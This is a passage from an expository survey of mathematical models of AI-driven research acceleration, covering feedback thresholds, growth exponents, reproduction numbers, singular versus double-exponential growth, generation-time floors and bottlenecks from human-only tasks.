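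His own argument for it is brief. He argued that small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But this example compares two people facing the same problems at the same time, whereas each successive machine would face the problems its predecessors had failed to solve, which are probably harder.

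A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on the thesis by replacing machine design with teaching. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, so a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would accept this conclusion, and Chalmers replied that being a 10 per cent better teacher may not make one's pupils 10 per cent better at teaching. The same doubt applies to machines designing machines until someone measures the effect.

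Whether the proportionality thesis holds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that machines gain 10 per cent per generation on some test. On a second test, which reports the logarithm of the first score, the same machines gain equal amounts each time, so their percentage gains shrink. Chalmers acknowledged this problem and asked for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence.

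He also restated the argument without referring to intelligence. This version needs only a capacity G for which any increase raises the ability to create systems with G at least proportionately. Programming skill might be such a capacity. A system could start far below human level and still set off the process if it had enough G to improve itself. The abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, would then grow too if they depend on G.

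### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the same question as one of investment. A system can use its ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more ability to reinvest. He called the yield from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduced the idea with the k of the Chicago pile, which he likened to a return on investment in neutrons. He noted in a footnote that he did not intend this as an argument by analogy.

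Yudkowsky used k to sort three positions in the debate. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this position is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an effort w returns only log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first return is about 6.908. Reinvesting it adds about 0.007, and each further round adds about a thousandth as much as the one before.

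A k slightly above 1 produces "intelligence combustion". The world economy, in which clever people reinvest their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view AI would continue the pattern at a faster rate. Yudkowsky roughly attributed this position to the economist Robin Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

In the third position, an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the reinvestment time is short. Its supporters argue that an AI could use its discoveries to make changes to itself equivalent to larger brains or faster neurons, which people have never been able to do. They also argue that human evolution didn't need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in intelligence, though Yudkowsky called his own summary of that evidence incredibly oversimplified.

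These uses of k differ slightly from its use for a nuclear pile, where any fixed k above 1 makes the number of neutrons grow exponentially and a higher k only makes that growth faster. Yudkowsky instead places exponential economic growth just above k = 1 and uses higher values for growth that is faster than exponential. The difference arises because exponential growth requires k above 1 when k counts units of some resource, but k of exactly 1 when it counts proportional improvements, as in Chalmers's thesis. In the second case, any k above 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth.

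Yudkowsky knew that his three cases reduced several independent variables to one. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Economists already had an equation that could do part of this.

### The condition from Jones's research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

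When researchers apply it to AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 52 per cent more progress. The exponent β is positive and reflects how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

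Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If labour stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 0.5, it falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, labour has to increase by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles, which is about 1.78 for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Each doubling of labour therefore supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio, called r or the returns to research, is 1.2 here. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of doublings of A for each doubling of cumulative effort.

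Suppose AI does all the research. With fixed computing power C, better algorithms let developers run more automated researchers, so L = C·A. Each doubling of A then doubles the labour. In the example, steady growth needs only 1.78 times as much labour, so progress speeds up. If β is 0.75 instead, steady growth needs 2.38 times as much, so progress slows down.

Substituting C·A for L in the equation gives

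dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently, when r = λ/β > 1. Forethought's toy model with research papers, described earlier, is the case λ = 1. In that model, r is about 1.7 when each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and about 0.63 when it takes three times as many.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 11.2 months, the tenth takes 6.4 months, and all ten take about seven and a half years. For β = 0.75, p is 0.85 and r is 0.8. With the same first doubling time, the second doubling takes 13.3 months, the tenth takes nearly 31 months, and all ten take almost 17 years. In both cases, the ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold.

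The derivation assumes that AI can already do research as well as people can and that better algorithms are used only to run more AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. It treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent and presumably would where that was more productive.

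The equation can also cover partial automation. Suppose that a fixed number of people work alongside the AI and that their labour is interchangeable with its labour. A 1 per cent rise in A then raises total research labour by only s per cent, where s is the AI's share of the labour. Growth speeds up once λs exceeds β, which is equivalent to s exceeding 1/r. With r = 1.2, growth slows until AI does five sixths of the work, then speeds up. Compared with that low point, growth is about 16 per cent faster when AI does half of the work and 22 per cent faster when it does 99 per cent.

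In this model, a level of automation is a threshold, but its position depends on r. If r were 5, AI would need to do only a fifth of the work, while if r were below 1, even full automation would not be enough. The result fits the reading of Turing's analogy in which improvements are bricks, because each improvement raises the AI's share of the labour and so strengthens the feedback. The result would not hold if only people could do some necessary tasks, because more AI labour could not replace theirs.

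### Adding up the loops

AI research has more than one feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that covers any number of loops. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce, and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all loops that lead from A back to dA/dt. Acceleration is self-sustaining when this total exceeds 1.

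The critical value is 1 because the growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by 1.1 per cent, the growth rate goes up by about 0.1 per cent. If it raises dA/dt by 0.9 per cent, the growth rate goes down by about the same amount.

Their baseline model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, that 1 per cent better algorithms raise a capability score by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent rise in the score raises the rate of improvement by 0.25 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the total is 0.9, which is subcritical. If the 0.25 were 0.35 instead,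 the total would be 1.1, which is supercritical.

Multiplying the elasticities around the loop also removes part of Chalmers's problem with scales. Squaring the capability score doubles the elasticity leading into it and halves the one leading out, so their product stays the same. The scale for A still matters, but A has a more natural scale than intelligence does because it is a ratio of amounts of computing.

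Cunningham and colleagues also express the condition as a ratio, the strength of the core loop divided by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop. The ratio is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, in the first example and 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, in the second. The sum and the ratio cross 1 together but differ everywhere else, so "a feedback of 0.9" is ambiguous. In Jones's equation with L = C·A, the sum is p and the ratio is r.

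Of these two numbers, r corresponds to k. Suppose research is growing steadily with r = 0.8 and the computing power available for it becomes permanently 1 per cent larger. The extra research eventually makes algorithms 0.8 per cent better than they would have been. The better algorithms are equivalent to 0.8 per cent more labour, which leads to a further gain of 0.64 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to 4 per cent, five times the gain from the first round alone. A subcritical loop can thus greatly amplify an outside input, just as a subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from a source.

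In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors explain why they ask how strong the feedback is rather than whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. The two authors consider the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. In the example above, raising the elasticity for this link from 0.25 to 0.35 moved the system across the threshold.

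### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a slight increase in AI capability would grow or shrink over later rounds of development. The answer depends on whether a reproduction number, χa/σ, is above or below its critical value of 1.

The recursive gain, a, is the proportional boost to later research productivity from each unit of extra capability, assuming that nothing prevents developers from using it. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this boost, between 0 and 1, that survives evaluation, testing and integration to reach the next system. Closure differs from autonomy because it can be high even when people take part at every stage, if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous process if most of the output fails evaluation. Frontier hardening, σ, is the proportional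 rate at which further progress becomes harder as capability rises.

Leaving aside the delay before an improvement feeds back, which changes the pace but not the critical value, the model is

dx/dt = b·f(x)·e^Φ(x)

Here x is capability and b is baseline productivity, which depends on people, money and equipment. The function f falls at the proportional rate σ as x rises, and Φ is the accumulated feedback, which rises at the rate χa. If σ is 2 and χa is 3, a lead of 0.01 in x slows progress by about 2 per cent through hardening and speeds it up by about 3 per cent through feedback. The lead therefore widens, and the reproduction number is 1.5.

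Baseline productivity multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect whether the system is above or below the threshold. A laboratory that doubles its research effort might progress twice as fast with the same reproduction number. Similarly, a reactor can be critical at half a watt or at 200 watts. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a supercritical system. More computing could still raise the reproduction number indirectly, for instance by letting developers test more of the AI's ideas.

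One of Burtsev's simulations shows that weak, subcritical feedback can save decades if it acts for long enough. He places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 on a capability scale with a limit of 1, and sets the baseline so that they arrive after 24 and 96 years without feedback. In his weakest feedback scenario, the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.18, yet they arrive after about 21 and 74 years. He chose the strength of the feedback and the hardening for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts.

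### How the three conditions agree

Burtsev describes his condition as closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. In a simple case the two conditions are the same, and both reduce to Jones's ratio λ/β. The following derivation, which comes from neither paper, assumes constant coefficients, no delay, and AI labour proportional to A.

Burtsev measures capability by the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. If the cost of each task is inversely proportional to A, then x is ln A, apart from a constant. The rate of change of ln A is dA/dt divided by A, so the equation with L = C·A becomes

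dx/dt = δC^λ · e^(−βx) · e^(λx)

The three factors correspond to Burtsev's. The first, baseline productivity b, is δC^λ. The second, f, falls at the proportional rate β, so σ = β. The third, the feedback, gives Φ = λx and χa = λ. Burtsev's reproduction number is therefore λ/β.

Cunningham and colleagues give the direct loop a strength of 1 − β, the exponent of A in Jones's equation. In the other loop, a 1 per cent rise in A brings 1 per cent more AI labour, which raises dA/dt by λ per cent, so the loop's strength is λ. The two strengths add up to 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Dividing the second loop's strength, λ, by 1 minus the direct loop's strength, 1 − (1 − β), gives λ/β again.

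This agreement shows that the papers mean the same thing by a threshold. It adds no evidence that AI research has crossed or will cross one, because in this case both models make the same assumption about how research responds to labour. The derivation also determines only the product χa, not the two factors separately. With λ = 0.6, AI might offer a gain of 0.6 that developers use in full or a gain of 1.2 that they use by half, and the observed values of A would be the same.

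The threshold also depends on using x = ln A as the measure of capability. If A itself is the measure and the equation is split into hardening and feedback in the same way, then for β above 1 the hardening is (β − 1)/A and the feedback is λ/A, which gives a reproduction number of λ/(β − 1). This reaches 1 at p = 0, where A grows by the same amount each year, whereas λ/β reaches 1 at p = 1, where A grows by the same percentage each year. Both scales are valid, but they define acceleration differently, so the same research process can be supercritical on one and subcritical on the other.

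### Several laboratories

The discussion so far assumes that all improvements feed back into a single system. But laboratories read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one can lead to improvements at others. Burtsev represents these effects with a matrix. Its diagonal entries give the feedback within each laboratory, and the other entries give the feedback from one laboratory to another. With no delays, the network is supercritical when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the total eventually grows in each round, exceeds 1.

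Two laboratories might each have an internal feedback of 0.7 and a cross-feedback of 0.5 to the other. Alone, each is subcritical, and one improvement leads to only about 0.03 of a new one in the tenth round. Together, one improvement at the first laboratory leads to 0.7 there and 0.5 at the second, a total of 1.2. The next round brings 0.74 and 0.70, a total of 1.44, and by the tenth round the total is about 6.2. The total grows each round by a factor of 1.2, which is the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix (0.7 + 0.5).

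Similarly, each half of a critical pile loses too many neutrons to sustain a reaction on its own, but when the halves are side by side, each catches some of the neutrons the other loses.

Two subcritical laboratories can become jointly supercritical only if each influences the other. If the second laboratory learns from the first but gives nothing back, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.7 however much the second learns. The pair becomes supercritical when the product of their cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the amounts by which their internal feedbacks fall short of 1. Here the products are 0.25 and 0.09, so the pair is supercritical. With more laboratories, each link can be weaker. Ten laboratories, each with an internal feedback of 0.7, would need a cross-feedback of only slightly more than 0.033 between every pair.

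Burtsev compares three imaginary networks. An open one, made up of three individually subcritical groups with strong links between them, takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Closed laboratories with weak links take 6.1 years, even though the leading laboratory starts exactly at the critical value. A third network, of competing blocs, takes about 4.4 years. The open network is fastest despite having the lowest baseline effort, which supports his point about links. But feedback delays also differ between the networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of openness alone.

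The size of the effect also depends on whether laboratories compete for the same ideas. In Burtsev's equations, a laboratory's progress becomes harder only as that laboratory itself advances. If a discovery at one laboratory also used up ideas that the other might have had, the loss would offset part of the cross-feedback. If it offset 0.3 of the 0.5, the pair's largest eigenvalue would be 0.9, and the laboratories would be subcritical even together.

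A threshold therefore belongs to a network of connected research, and whether the network has crossed it depends on where one draws the boundary. A company could correctly report that its own feedback is 0.7 while the industry as a whole is supercritical. An AI system that rewrites its own code, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, might contribute only one entry to the matrix. As long as none of the influences between groups is negative, widening the boundary never lowers the largest eigenvalue and may raise it. A company could push a supercritical industry below the threshold by keeping its discoveries to itself, without making its own researchers any less productive.

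The system can also be defined to include the wider economy. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI generates income that pays for more computing power and data. They show that an eigenvalue condition from Tom Davidson and his co-authors reduces to a sum of three terms, which cover the software loop, the computing and data used to train AI, and the computing used for experiments and for running AI researchers. With invented strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, no loop would reach the threshold of 1 alone, but the total would be 1.05. This system would be subcritical if computing power were held fixed, but supercritical if investment were counted as part of it.

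## How fast growth becomes after the threshold is crossed

When the total feedback passes 1, the growth rate stops falling and starts to rise. How fast progress becomes after that depends on how far above the threshold the system gets and how long each pass around the loop takes.

### Growth below, at and above p = 1

When AI does all the research, Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = cA^p, where A is algorithmic efficiency and p is the growth exponent. Let A₀ be the starting value of A, and let g = cA₀^(p−1) be its starting growth rate. For any p other than 1, the solution is

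A(t) = A₀[1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

Below p = 1, A eventually grows as a power of time. It rises in a straight line at p = 0, as the square of time at p = 0.5 and as the tenth power at p = 0.9. It never stops growing, but its percentage growth keeps falling if p is below 1. At p = 1, growth is exponential, with A = A₀e^(gt). Above 1, the expression in square brackets falls to zero at

t* = 1/[(p − 1)g] = A₀^(1−p)/[c(p − 1)]

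and A goes to infinity on that date. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is singular, and t* is the position of its vertical asymptote. If A starts out growing at a rate of 50 per cent a year, the asymptote is 2 years away at p = 2, 4 years away at p = 1.5, 20 at p = 1.1 and 200 at p = 1.01.

The table compares three systems that all start at A = 1 with a growth rate that would double A every year if it stayed constant.

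| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14 | 882 | 16,384 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

After two years, the system above the threshold is only about 21 per cent ahead of the one below it, a gap that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. After 14 years, the system above the threshold is five months from its vertical asymptote.

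In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled the technological singularity, an idea popularised by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Moravec assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power, V. In the version he considered most realistic, people add knowledge at a steady rate of 1 and computers add it at a rate of V. Computing power then grows at a proportional rate of 1 + V, and the solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which goes to infinity as t approaches 0.

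Suppose people alone would double computing power every two years. Fourteen years before the asymptote, computers do less than 1 per cent of the work, and growth is less than 1 per cent faster than it would be with people alone. Three years before it, computers do a little over a third of the work, and growth is more than 50 per cent faster. Six months before it, growth is about six times as fast. The growth rate rises throughout, so the system is supercritical from the beginning, but for most of its history a plot of computing power would look like an ordinary exponential.

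Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was too optimistic and tried weaker ones. The model still produces a singularity if V is the square of knowledge, but growth is exponential if V is proportional to knowledge. He couldn't solve the cases in between, and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be "non-computably rapid".

### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

Moravec himself found that guess to be wrong in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He first confirmed that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, however distant. He then tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which is only slightly faster than proportional growth. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at every time. Squaring the factor in brackets gives a singularity again, at t = 1. At t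 = 0.5, x is 1.9 in the original version and 2.7 in the squared one, so the two still look alike. At t = 0.9, x is 4.3 in the original and about 8,100 in the squared version.

The general condition is in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Toby Ord of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote and Forethought published in August 2026. Suppose A grows according to dA/dt = f(A), for any function f that stays positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

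t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. For f(A) = cA^p, the integral is finite when p is above 1, where it gives the date already stated, and infinite when p is 1 or less.

For f(A) = A log A, the integral is also infinite, but it grows very slowly, like log(log A), which is only about 5.4 when A is 10¹⁰⁰. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), another double exponential. Starting from 2, A passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three.

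By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the total feedback in this case is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.22 when A is 100 and 1.07 when A is a million. Because it always exceeds 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, but A does not become infinite in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration and singular growth occur together in the earlier equation only because p is constant there.

Ord describes one way AI research could land in this gap. If each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, because researchers benefit weakly from one another's work, then A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord acknowledges that the gap is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push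 growth out of it. The gap therefore matters little as long as improvements feed back instantly.

Asking about asymptotes is useful because the answer depends less on how one measures capability. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale, but if A goes to infinity on some date, log A goes to infinity on the same date.

Growth that reaches infinity on one scale can still be finite on a scale that has a maximum. A system that succeeds at 99 per cent of its tasks fails once in a hundred on average, and one that succeeds at 99.9 per cent fails once in a thousand. If its success rate reaches 100 per cent on some date, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity on that date, although the success rate has risen by at most one percentage point. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete half the time, behaves somewhat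 like this. It could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

### Improvements that arrive in rounds

AI developers design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one, so improvements feed back in rounds, which changes the mathematics of growth.

If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, A is 2 after the first round. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dn = A², where n counts rounds, reaches infinity at that same point, n = 1. The round-by-round process continues to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and passes ten trillion in the sixth round, which ends after eighteen months if each round takes three. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

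Growth in rounds can be singular only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord proves a theorem about this. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ⋯ have a finite sum
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ⋯ add up to infinity

If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish by any date, and finitely many finite improvements can't make A infinite. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. Both conditions are therefore necessary, and meeting one by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. They are also sufficient, because when both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within the finite sum of the times, and A passes every finite level before that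 time is up.

The theorem classifies some cases strangely, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ has no finite sum, so growth isn't singular. Yet A, starting from 1, passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in the fourth round, after a little over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so growth is singular, with an asymptote at about 100.6 years. But A has risen by only about 69 after 50 years and by about 516 after 100.

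So whether growth is "singular" is a poor guide to its speed at any level of capability that matters in practice. AI progress could have no singularity and still be far faster than anyone could follow. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a literal infinity. A model must stop being accurate at its asymptote, and its useful predictions are those for the period before it.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

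Ord illustrates both conditions with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early machine learning researcher. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI has just taken over the research that makes them faster. Once speed has doubled, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The doublings finish at 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and because the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ⋯ adds up to 4, infinitely many have taken place by the end of year 4. The millionfold improvement (20 doublings) comes about two minutes before then.

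Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, perhaps because manufacturing a new chip takes that long whoever designs it. The first four doublings are unaffected, and A is still 16 times its starting value at 3.75 years. After that, every doubling takes a quarter of a year. A reaches 32 times its starting value at year 4, 512 times at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6. Growth after the first four doublings is therefore exponential, at sixteenfold a year, and no longer has an asymptote. The millionfold improvement comes at 7.75 years instead of just before 4.

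The two histories are identical for the first 3.75 years, so nobody could tell from the record of that period whether growth would approach an asymptote or settle into a steady exponential. The floor removes the asymptote, but growth would still be extremely fast, at sixteenfold a year.

Solomonoff's own model was less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had the cost of computing halve every four years, and every two years once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in total ability. In his equations, c is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. Spending on AI computers adds to c, and a larger c makes computing cheaper faster. Combining the two effects gives

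dc/dt = 0.0867(c² − 1) + s

where s is annual spending, as a share of what it would cost at the start to match the human community. For large c, this behaves like the growth equation with p = 2, so any positive spending leads to an asymptote. Solomonoff dated it at 4.62 years for s = 1, 11.11 for s = 0.1 and 21.51 for s = 0.01. (Integrating his equation gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting spending to a hundredth delays the asymptote less than fivefold.

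He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He expected a community at least a hundred times as large, which he compared to a century of inventions arriving in a single year. He said his most doubtful assumption was that new technologies would keep making computing cheaper.

Another doubtful assumption is that twice the research capacity halves the time to the next doubling. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) questions this because research teams may duplicate one another's work, the effect that λ represents in Jones's equation. Solomonoff suspected the opposite for machines, arguing in an afterthought to his essay that the parts of one large machine would share their thoughts so fully that n times the capacity would give much more than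 n times the output. If Trammell's concern is right, Solomonoff's asymptote comes later but doesn't vanish. With s = 0.1 and a community c times as large making progress only c^0.6 times as fast, it comes after about 16 years instead of 11. The asymptote remains because Solomonoff's equations don't include the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements, which could remove it.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky raised a related doubt with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. He thought it would be very wrong to predict that chip progress would fall back to its 1998 pace if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. Better computers had evidently not made the engineers proportionally faster. This counts against the assumption of proportional speedup for computers that people use as tools. Solomonoff's machines are the researchers, so a faster computer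 speeds up all of the thinking, though not the building of factories.

### How short a generation can get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can shorten generation times towards zero, and considers a floor on these times one of the most likely ways for the acceleration to end. In his examples of improvement loops, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, improving the way developers first train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The very short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) similarly rank the software loop as the fastest and chip production, which requires new factories, as the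 slowest.

If each round multiplies capability by a constant factor and rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as the rounds shorten, and settles into a much faster exponential once they reach the minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round makes AI 20 per cent better, that the first takes a year, and that each later one is 10 per cent shorter, down to a minimum of one month. Capability grows by about 20 per cent a year at first, by about 44 per cent a year after five years, and about ninefold a year after nine years. With no minimum, capability would approach infinity at year 10. The transition between the two exponentials takes about nine years, and each round differs only slightly from the one before it.

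Policymakers might therefore learn more from generation times than from a forecast of the asymptote, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. Doubling times are not a substitute, since they can shrink either because the rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more. Shrinking doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is singular.

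### Just above the threshold

Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delay from a different direction. He follows a small disturbance, such as a slight lead in capability, and calculates how fast it grows when the feedback takes a time τ to return. Close to the threshold, its growth rate is approximately

vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

Here R is the reproduction number, v is how fast capability is advancing, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The rate is zero at R = 1 and rises smoothly as R increases. A system just past the threshold therefore amplifies disturbances, but hardly any faster than one that has not crossed it.

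Speeding up research raises this rate only to a point. When v is very large, the disturbance multiplies by R on each pass, which takes τ, so its growth rate approaches ln(R)/τ. With a delay of half a year, the shortest possible doubling time is about 0.85 years at R = 1.5 and about 3.6 years at R = 1.1. A laboratory can't get below these limits by adding researchers or computers. It has to shorten the delay or raise R. Delayed neutrons limit a slightly supercritical reactor in much the same way.

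Amplification is far slower at ordinary research speeds. With the starting values of v and σ in Burtsev's simulations and everything else held fixed, a disturbance would take about 18 years to double at R = 1.5 and almost 90 years at R = 1.1.

His simulations, which differ only in the strength of the feedback, let these values change as capability rises. The table adds the peak value of R and the range in which R exceeds 1, both derived from his formulas. Human-level AI is at 0.5 on his capability scale and superintelligence is at 0.8.

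| Feedback strength | Peak R | Capability range with R above 1 | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | none | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a feedback strength of 3, R barely exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before human-level AI. The entire climb from human level to superintelligence is subcritical, but it takes about 12 years instead of 72 because the accumulated feedback still multiplies the pace of research. The system reaches both human level and superintelligence while supercritical only at a strength of 15.

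Progress can be fast without feedback. In Burtsev's model, doubling baseline productivity with no feedback leads to human-level AI after 12 years, slightly sooner than in the supercritical run with a feedback strength of 3.

### A jump or a change of regime

People sometimes call the onset of self-sustaining improvement a phase change, but the term covers two different kinds of event. Water boiling at ordinary pressure expands more than a thousandfold at a single temperature. Iron loses its magnetism gradually as it heats up, reaching zero at about 770°C. That temperature is a definite threshold, because above it the iron can't stay magnetised on its own, but the magnetism is already very weak a degree below it.

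As with the iron, the growth rate does not jump when p passes 1. It switches from falling to rising, which determines the long run but has almost no effect on the next few months. Growth near the end of Solomonoff's series would still look like a jump to anyone who checked once a year, even though each doubling follows smoothly from the last.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called a transition that takes years a soft takeoff and one that takes a very short time a hard takeoff. He added that people might still dispute afterwards when a soft takeoff began and ended. He listed Kurzweil and Moravec under soft takeoff. Moravec's equations have an asymptote, so singular growth is compatible with a soft takeoff.

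Burtsev explicitly claims a change of regime. He writes that a system can become supercritical before any acceleration is visible, and that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also concerns whether the growth rate keeps rising. Forethought claims that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. This acceleration is steeper, but the model is still continuous. Yudkowsky comes closest to predicting a jump, but his argument depends on steeply rising feedback as well as a threshold.

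Ord's phases are gradual too, and he doubts that they will happen. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. This doesn't reassure him much, because even without a change in the shape of the curve, AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade's worth of progress each year and many of the same dangers.

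## Bottlenecks and ceilings that weaken the feedback

Every feedback threshold described so far is a condition on elasticities, which only describe how a system responds at one point. If AI that is 1 per cent better makes research 0.9 per cent faster today, the response may be much weaker once AI is ten times better. A system can therefore cross the threshold, accelerate for a while and drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and think AI progress is likely to have some. A spurt can end because an input that does not grow with AI capability limits what the other inputs can achieve (a bottleneck), or because some part of the system can't get much better (a ceiling).

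### Tasks that only people can do

Research requires someone to choose a question, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. According to the weak-link argument, if AI speeds up every step but one, that step limits how fast research can go. Cunningham and colleagues give research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, as an example of a possible slow step.

If the steps only people can do initially take a tenth of a project's time, and AI does the rest at a speed A, which starts at 1, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/A times its original time. Research is 5.3 times as fast at A = 10 and 9.2 times as fast at A = 100, but it never becomes ten times as fast. The table combines this with β = 0.5 from Jones's equation, so each doubling of A also makes further progress harder.

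| A | Speed of research | Total feedback | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 0.76 | 1.47 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

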